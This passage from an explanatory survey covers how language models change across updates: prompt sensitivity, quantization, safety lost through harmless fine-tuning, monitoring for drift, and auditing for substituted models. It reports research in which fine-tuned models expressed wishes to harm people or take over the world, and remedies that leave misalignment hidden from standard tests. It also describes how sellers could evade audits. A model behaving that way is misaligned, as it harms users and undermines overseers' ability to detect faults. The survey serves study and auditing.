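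Flips matter most to people who use a model for the same few tasks every day. If a new version fails at one of those tasks, improvements on other people's tasks don't help them.

### Wording and format of prompts

The best-known early experiment changed only the layout of prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested 53 tasks, with each prompt written in ten formats that a reasonable person might choose. The formats differed in details such as capitalisation, spacing, the punctuation after a label like "Answer", and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. The researchers calculated the spread for each task, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several open models, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5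 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats.

A spread shows how much performance a team could lose by choosing the worst format instead of the best. A typical edit would reduce performance by less. As researchers try more formats, the spread can only grow or stay the same.

The scoring method may have inflated these figures too. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other options, without reading a full reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with rigid methods like this one, and also had another language model judge whether each answer was correct in meaning. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the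 judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rigid scoring also gave steady results on a maths test where the software could recognise equivalent expressions.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. That seems right for average scores, but individual answers still changed in their own human evaluation. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 prompt templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Any two templates would disagree less often, because 12 templates offer many more chances for a difference.

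More recent models are still sensitive to some changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark questions in ways that kept the correct answer the same, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open models. For each kind of alteration, they recorded the drop in accuracy from the most damaging version and averaged it over six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the drops in percentage points for four of the models:

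| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but they mostly come from users. A company that edits a prompt is more likely to reword it or change the characters around it. Extra characters lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points, which fits OpenAI's conclusion that two stray newlines had not harmed Codex. Paraphrasing was almost harmless for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its score might fall less at ordinary settings. They also ran each test only once, so the worst of several results will partly reflect chance.

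Small changes can have larger effects in combination. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations at once to Qwen3-8B, accuracy on one benchmark fell by up to about 45%, much more than with either one alone. The order of the alterations also affected the result. OpenAI suspected a similar interaction among the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Repeating a test with the same prompt does not show whether a small change in wording would alter the results. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models with two similar prompts that asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same data. Some models returned nearly the same genes for both prompts, while others returned lists with very little overlap. Yet each prompt could give very stable results when it was run again.

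The size of an edit also predicts its effect poorly. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes 67 edits to an AI agent's tools, ranging from changing one field to changing a whole tool. The smallest kind of edit, replacing a tool's description, harmed the performance of the model Hunyuan-3-High the most. However, the new descriptions changed the information the model had about the tool, not just the wording. The test also used only 25 tasks, of which the unaltered agent had solved 16.

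Attempts to make models less sensitive to small prompt changes have had limited success. Step-by-step reasoning made Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but typos and similar errors still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction is phrased in a way that was absent from their training.

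### Compression and lower precision

Companies can make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means rounding its weights so they can be stored with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared models quantized by six methods with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks, mostly using chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

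Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance of gains and losses by how close the model's top choices are. On a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to, but wrong answers change more often. Rounding shifts the probabilities a little, which is more likely to swap the top two choices when they are close. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. With one 4-bit method, Yi-34B changed 5.8% of its right answers and 18.4% of its wrong ones.

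Suppose, with similar proportions, that a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression changes 5% of the right answers, so 30 become wrong. It also changes 18% of the 400 wrong answers, or 72. If 30 of those 72 become right, slightly more than the one in three expected from random guessing, the score stays the same.

One 8-bit method, a version of GPTQ, caused almost no flips. Two other methods flipped 2–4% of answers to trivia questions but 12–30% of answers to maths word problems, probably because a long calculation gives a small error more chances to change the answer. GPT-4 also judged compressed models with many flips to be worse than the originals in open-ended conversation, so multiple-choice scores could stay stable even when users would notice a decline.

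*HiFA4* argues for counting losses separately from gains, on the grounds that gains are often due to chance, while losses show that the model can no longer do something it used to do reliably. Dutta and colleagues found that answers change most often when the model is least sure, which suggests that many losses are due to chance too. Counting losses separately still makes sense, because a user who gets a wrong answer is no better off if the model was unsure of its earlier correct one.

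*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) accepts that modern low-precision formats lose almost no accuracy, but finds that they interact with caching. Reusing cached calculations instead of redoing them slightly changes the numbers and occasionally changes the answer, and quantization affects how often this happens. A company that tested a compressed model with caching turned off might therefore miss some of the changed answers its users will see.

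The number of bits also does not reliably indicate how closely a compressed model will follow the original. According to *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), newer 3-bit and 4-bit methods often match or beat an older 5-bit one. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments on small models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeating the same calculation many times. At 8 bits, each repetition shrank the rounding error, and accuracy matched the original. With one 4-bit method, the error grew, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.7%. Chatbots work differently, so the safe level of precision may not be the same for them.

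### Safety lost through harmless training

Fine-tuning is a short period of further training on a chosen set of examples. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and the companies use similar methods themselves.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful replies. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got the worst rating.

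| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The researchers went through each dataset only once and, for Llama, used the officially recommended settings. More aggressive settings generally made the damage worse. Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. Adding 500 such examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

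*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and another is that it depends on a small part of the weights. Either would make safety training easy to overwrite. For example, a model that learns from thousands of examples to start helping immediately may stop opening its replies with a refusal, even if no example involved a harmful request.

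The choice of fine-tuning data can greatly affect a model's safety. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate at which models complied with unsafe requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. But the researchers filtered the recordings by proximity, so this figure does not show the effect of fine-tuning on a random sample of harmless data.

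The results of Qi and colleagues are good evidence that a customer can accidentally weaken a model's safety. They are weaker evidence about the companies' own updates, which normally include safety data and safety tests. The models in the study also date from 2023.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this broad change in behaviour after narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions that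 Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had each model complete each sentence three times. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but wrote about confronting the person with a gun when trained on insecure code.

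GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on this test and 23.1 on a test of deception. Of the 12 open models, two showed the effect in both training runs, three in one run, and seven in neither. The two that showed it in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters, so the null results from smaller models are less reassuring about the large models that companies deploy.

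#### What makes it spread

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable. They recorded the original model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts. The closer the activity for a prompt was to the average for the training examples, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

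This figure probably overstates how well the method would work on a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and compared group averages, which removes much of the noise, and they chose the layer of the model that gave the best result. A language model produced the scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.6).

The researchers also tested whether the format of the training data matters. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, for instance, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This suggests that two training sets with the same faults can have very different effects, so a reviewer who looks only at the content could misjudge the risk.

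*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that seemingly minor properties of the data made a large difference. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

#### Whether the remedies work

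Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. They saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where an open model became misaligned, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the new skill and showed no significant misalignment. They could not save such copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

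In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no good run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Early stopping may therefore work partly by leaving the model less thoroughly trained, in ways that a test of the skill does not measure.

Other remedies can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three: mixing the bad data with harmless data, training on good examples afterwards, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting adds instructions asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model is less likely to show it when those instructions are absent. All three could make a model look well-behaved under standard tests while it still misbehaved in contexts that resembled the bad training data. If the bad data was code,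 for example, a test of everyday questions might miss the problem.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, threshold and prompts used, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. A low overall rate can also hide a large shift in one behaviour.

### How close the experiments come to real updates

Researchers often choose changes they expect to cause trouble, or report only the worst of several results. Both are sensible ways to find out what can go wrong, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary update causes harm.

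| Change tested | How researchers chose it | Nearest real change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt formats | Sampled plausible formats, then compared the best and worst | A company rewrites a prompt template |
| Compression | Used standard public methods | A company switches to cheaper serving |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Used popular public datasets | A customer adapts a model |
| Insecure code | Used deliberately harmful examples | A company misses a fault in its training data |

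The compression experiments are probably the most realistic, because companies can use the same methods. The insecure-code experiments are the least realistic, since no company would knowingly train an assistant on insecure code, though one could do something similar by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their reward signals, without any harmful training data.

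Other researchers have compared successive releases of the same model, which avoids choosing an artificial change. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. Each model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and a question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by more than random variation would explain.

Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points and Qwen's by 2.8, and most questions showed no reliable change. But the newer Qwen did better on 306 questions and worse on 254, together 28% of the test. The paper gives conflicting totals of 426 and 591 changed questions for Llama, so the share was either 21% or 30%. Llama's losses were concentrated in physics and Qwen's in law.

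Chance may explain some of these changes. Cacioli shuffled the version labels to estimate the range of changes expected by chance. Qwen's 254 losses were within that range, but Llama's losses were outside it.

Cacioli also checked how well a single answer per question would have detected the changes in Llama. This test marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Many of the flip counts in other studies come from single answers, so they probably include some false alarms and miss some real changes.

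Sheng and Lu compared releases from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and classed three of the updates as minor. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points in those three, but every update introduced errors on some questions the older model had answered correctly. In their five main comparisons, the older models solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and each newer version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In one of the stranger failures, Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, though Qwen 2.5 had correctly chosen the blue whale.

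These two studies used real updates, but only to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. A new release is also a bigger change than a new line in a system prompt. Anthropic's ablation of the 25-word limit in Claude Code is a closer test of a prompt edit like that than any of these experiments.

### Training that reduces flips

Developers can train a new version to keep more of the old version's right answers. The method in *Positive-Congruent Training* makes the new model imitate the old one, with extra emphasis on examples that the old one got right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) takes the simpler approach of blending the two models' weights.

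Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied imitation to language models. They start with the new model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, on examples with known answers. When the model with its adapter predicts a token correctly, they train it to stay close to the new model, and when it does not, they train it to move closer to the old one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so more than half remained even in the best case.

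Echterhoff and colleagues also want the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes when it can't correct them, because users may have learned to work around them. That is reasonable for a summarising tool, but it would be a bad idea when the update is meant to remove a fault such as sycophancy.

Flips are harder to prevent when there is no single correct answer, as in most conversations. *FlipGuard* (2024) deals with this case by adding a constraint to preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies.

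Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model available instead. They used signals such as the new model's confidence to estimate which answers were most likely to have got worse, and sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. In three examples, the better of two signals identified 29% to 40% of the answers that had got worse. But the old model got some of the redirected requests wrong when the new one would have got them right. Only one of the three examples showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, and Sheng and Lu had picked the signal after seeing the results.

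## Detecting changes from outside the company

The researchers in these experiments had both versions of a model and usually knew how they differed. A customer, journalist or auditor can normally query only the current version and compare its answers with ones they saved earlier. From queries alone, it is much easier to tell whether something changed than to tell what changed or whether it matters.

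### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. They used the same prompts for both snapshots and a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

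| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers told apart from others | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that ran once extra text was stripped | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 went the other way on some tasks, and improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime numbers.

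A study of ChatGPT led to headlines about whether it was getting dumber. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from the first stage of training, which is expensive and which companies don't repeat. Companies do regularly fine-tune the model, and this affects which capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

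The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". The code score fell because the June model wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. The first version of the study did not check whether the code inside was correct.

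The figures in the table come from a later revision, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composites and also tested the code without the extra text. The June model's 51.1% is about what a model would get by calling every number composite, but the March model's 84.0% is harder to explain as guessing. The disagreement may come from how the two teams chose their composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model could apparently work through the easy cases. The June model did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

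Narayanan and Kapoor were right that none of this demonstrates a lost ability, but as they also pointed out, the effect on a user can be much the same. A program that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have worked about half the time in March and a tenth of the time in June, even though the code had improved. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

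Newer models also change in behaviour without losing abilities. Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 could all write correct Rust. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), the first three removed the test functions from a piece of Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28.

Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different, so they could not have detected an unannounced update. *ChatLog* (2023) instead asked ChatGPT the same questions every month, and some of them every day. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, under 5% on common benchmarks.

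Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey twice to both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 to measure random variation, a precaution that every such study needs. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% of answers changed between March and June. Most of that change was therefore more than noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this and later studies of drift and criticizes them all for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

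### Comparing two sets of outputs

Scores on a test need questions with known answers. A more general approach compares the text itself. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to them, so an auditor can run the original and check whether a company's service produces the same kind of output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

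1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set asks the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Sample about ten completions per prompt from the reference model and ten from the service, at the same settings.
3. Calculate how far apart the two sets are.
4. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" many times to see how often chance alone produces such a distance.

The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

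MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two completions drawn independently from the reference model, and y and y′ are two from the service. E means the average over such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two completions are. Gao and colleagues mainly use a kernel based on the number of positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. If the service runs the reference model unchanged, a pair from different sources should be as similar on average as a pair from one source, and the three terms cancel.

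Suppose the reference model writes "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the service writes "the cat lay down" and "the dog lay down". Let k be the share of positions at which two completions have the same word. The two reference completions match at three of four positions, so they score 0.75, and so do the two from the service. The four mixed pairs score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.5. The formula gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

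Shuffling the labels shows whether chance could easily produce a distance of 0.5. Four completions can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The real split gives 0.5 and the other two give −0.25. (The true value can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can.) The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the real one, which here is one in three. With only three splits it can't be lower, so four completions could never give convincing evidence, however different they looked. With 250 from each source there are far too many splits to try, so the software tries a random selection. If fewer than 1% of those give a distance at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

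A test's power is the share of real differences it detects. With ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). The test was much weaker at detecting weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. On the Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar, even for the most expensive endpoint.

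A difference is not necessarily dishonest or harmful. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter their output. One of them, Together AI, said that it quantised models, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

The method has a more basic limit with closed models such as Claude. Outsiders cannot run the original model themselves, so they can compare the service only with its own earlier output. This can reveal changes the company made after the first sample, but not any made before it.

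### Checking every hour

A yearly audit would have missed most of the incidents described so far, which lasted days or weeks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimate that running the MMD test hourly would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while their own method would cost 14 cents. Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens.

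Log probabilities contain much more information than the reply itself. If a model's probability of starting with "Yes" falls from 60% to 55%, an auditor who sees only the replies would need more than a thousand from each version to detect the change reliably. An auditor who sees the log probabilities can detect it after a few requests. In laboratory trials, this method often detected a single step of fine-tuning.

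Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, where users might expect stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The changes are probably real, because the researchers set a very high threshold, but nobody has confirmed them.

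The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made this kind of check more expensive.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same sensitivity from ordinary replies. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely token. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time. But for a few, which they call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding errors determine which one appears. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. They find these prompts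 by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer.

| Method | What it reads | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Completions of 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of 15 replies | 0.90 | $2.20 |

AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the MMD test, which Gao and colleagues designed for occasional audits. At temperature zero, the test reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The first two rows also come from an earlier set of trials than the third, and all the trials used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

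A single border input can give a false alarm. Even if the tie is intact, three replies will all start with the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), which looks the same as a broken tie. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over five inputs and counted a change only if it persisted for at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes at eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion, so a customer who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old name.

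At that pace, each endpoint would change two to three times a year. The log probability study found fewer than one change per endpoint per year. The two studies covered different services, many of them cheap copies of open models, so neither figure is much evidence of how often OpenAI or Anthropic changes its main products.

### Audits for substituted models

Some auditors want to know whether a seller is supplying the model it names. Sellers have a motive to substitute a cheaper one and may try to avoid detection.

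*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods against such a seller. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed copy. Asking the model for its name failed because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one. The MMD test detected some compressed models, but did no better than chance when the seller sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. Comparing outputs for an exact match also failed. Across 100 queries, commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of the researchers' own copy, even with each model set to pick the most likely token. Cai and colleagues think the most robust solution is secure hardware that certifies which model is running, but providers would have to install it.

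Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduce the number of queries by shifting work to the auditor. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one completion per prompt from the service, generates about 100 with an authentic copy, and checks whether the service's tokens rank as expected. The auditor again needs the model's weights.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays, which resell access to other companies' models, using only the text the models return. They ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because models pick some options more often than others even when the choice is supposed to be random. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. In trials with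 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method could detect almost every substitution. For the four models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by comparing which tools they choose.

Such sensitive tests also raise alarms when the model is the right one. When Miao and colleagues added neutral system prompts, shortened the output limit or slightly altered the sampling, some of these changes frequently triggered an alarm for three of the four models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, but up to 31% of its audits still failed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a different model 78% of the time. With the same model, it flagged a slight change of temperature only 8% of the time, but a change in reasoning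 effort 61% of the time.

Whether that last figure is a fault depends on the auditor's purpose. A buyer who wants to accuse a reseller of fraud needs to rule out ordinary settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose temperatures and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and that an auditor who uses a single reference setup confuses these choices with substitution. A buyer who only wants stable behaviour would want to know about changes in settings too. Users noticed when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, even though the model was the same.

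### Where false alarms come from

Random sampling is the most obvious source of false alarms, and frequent checking produces more of them. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each service. This is why the log probability study reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

A service can respond differently to the same prompt even when the randomness is removed from sampling. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order can change the total. On a machine that kept three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 if added from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers were added first. An auditor's results can therefore vary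 with how busy the service is. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of chip, which round differently.

User trials are harder to allow for. OpenAI gave its April 2025 update to a small group of users first, so an auditor in that group would have seen a change that most people had not yet received. Checking from several accounts at once helps. If two accounts get persistently different behaviour on the same day, a trial or a routing difference is more likely than a general update.

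Routing can also hide a fault by sending only some requests to the faulty servers. When Anthropic sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, an audit of 250 requests would have included about two of them. In the worst hour the share reached 16%, which is still below the level at which the MMD test failed in Cai and colleagues' trials, though their substitute was a compressed model rather than a misconfigured server.

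Chat apps add further noise, because they can search the web and the news changes daily. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked chatbots to score presidents' actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Every model's scores jumped from one day to the next. The researchers concluded that the news was probably not the cause, since the actions were months or years old. The more likely cause was the order of the questions, which they had changed each day.

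### What changed, and whether it matters

A p-value does not show what changed. The log probability method, for instance, cannot distinguish a new model from new chips. In simulations, Miao and colleagues could usually identify a substitute, but only if it was among candidates whose answers they had already collected.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for describing a change in words. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from the old and new versions and proposes a difference, such as "the second version gives fewer warnings". A blinded test on fresh prompts then checks whether the description distinguishes the two versions. An outsider could use this method only if they had saved enough of the old version's replies before it disappeared. Even then, they would learn how the behaviour changed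 but not why.

The size of a statistical difference is a poor guide to its importance. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two services explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test. Some pairs had a large MMD but nearly equal scores, often because the two services failed in different ways.

An auditor who cares about a particular harm has to measure that harm. The drop in the hypothetical pharmacy assistant's total score would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% cut-off. The drop on the 100 questions with a false premise would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so an outside tester who asked only those questions would have had stronger evidence from a fifth of the queries.

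Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a test of this targeted kind over 13 months. Models decided how much to invest in a startup, with only the founder's name and university varied, so each round was in effect a fairness audit. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly as before. Its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly (p = 0.005), although no single comparison remained significant after Facchini corrected for the number of comparisons. The results are decent evidence that the model's biases changed, but they only weakly indicate which ones.

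The result also shows two ways an audit can go out of date. GPT-4.1 kept its name while its behaviour apparently changed. The audit no longer covered the other three models, because their providers had retired two and withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. A company relying on the 2025 audit of any of those three would have needed a new audit, however stable the old model had been.

Model names that point to the latest version are even riskier. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one such name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

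*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) warns that a fixed public question used in repeated tests can end up in a model's training data, so a changed answer may mean only that the model has seen the question. A dishonest seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can avoid both problems by keeping some questions secret, but then other people can't check their results.

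## What companies disclose about updates and policy revisions

The easiest way for outsiders to learn what a company has changed is for the company to tell them. AI companies publish release notes, system prompts, descriptions of intended behaviour and usage policies, much of it voluntarily. Comparing these documents with each other, and with information that emerged later, gives some idea of how much a careful customer could have known at the time.

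### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes

In a post about its April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. Later in the post, it made a weaker promise to "try to communicate" subtle changes that can "meaningfully change how people interact with ChatGPT". Under the weaker promise, OpenAI must first judge whether a change is meaningful, and it had misjudged the April update.

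OpenAI published a short note about the April update, saying that "subtle changes to the way it responds" made GPT-4o "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Nobody could have predicted from this that the model would praise people for stopping their medication. OpenAI's notes were poor partly because the company didn't know how to write better ones. In August 2024, it opened another GPT-4o note with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it was still researching how to measure and describe changes in behaviour in any detail.

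OpenAI keeps a page of model release notes, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* copies. From the promise to the end of October 2026, the notes include ten entries about changed behaviour in a model or mode that people were already using:

| Date of entry | What changed | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
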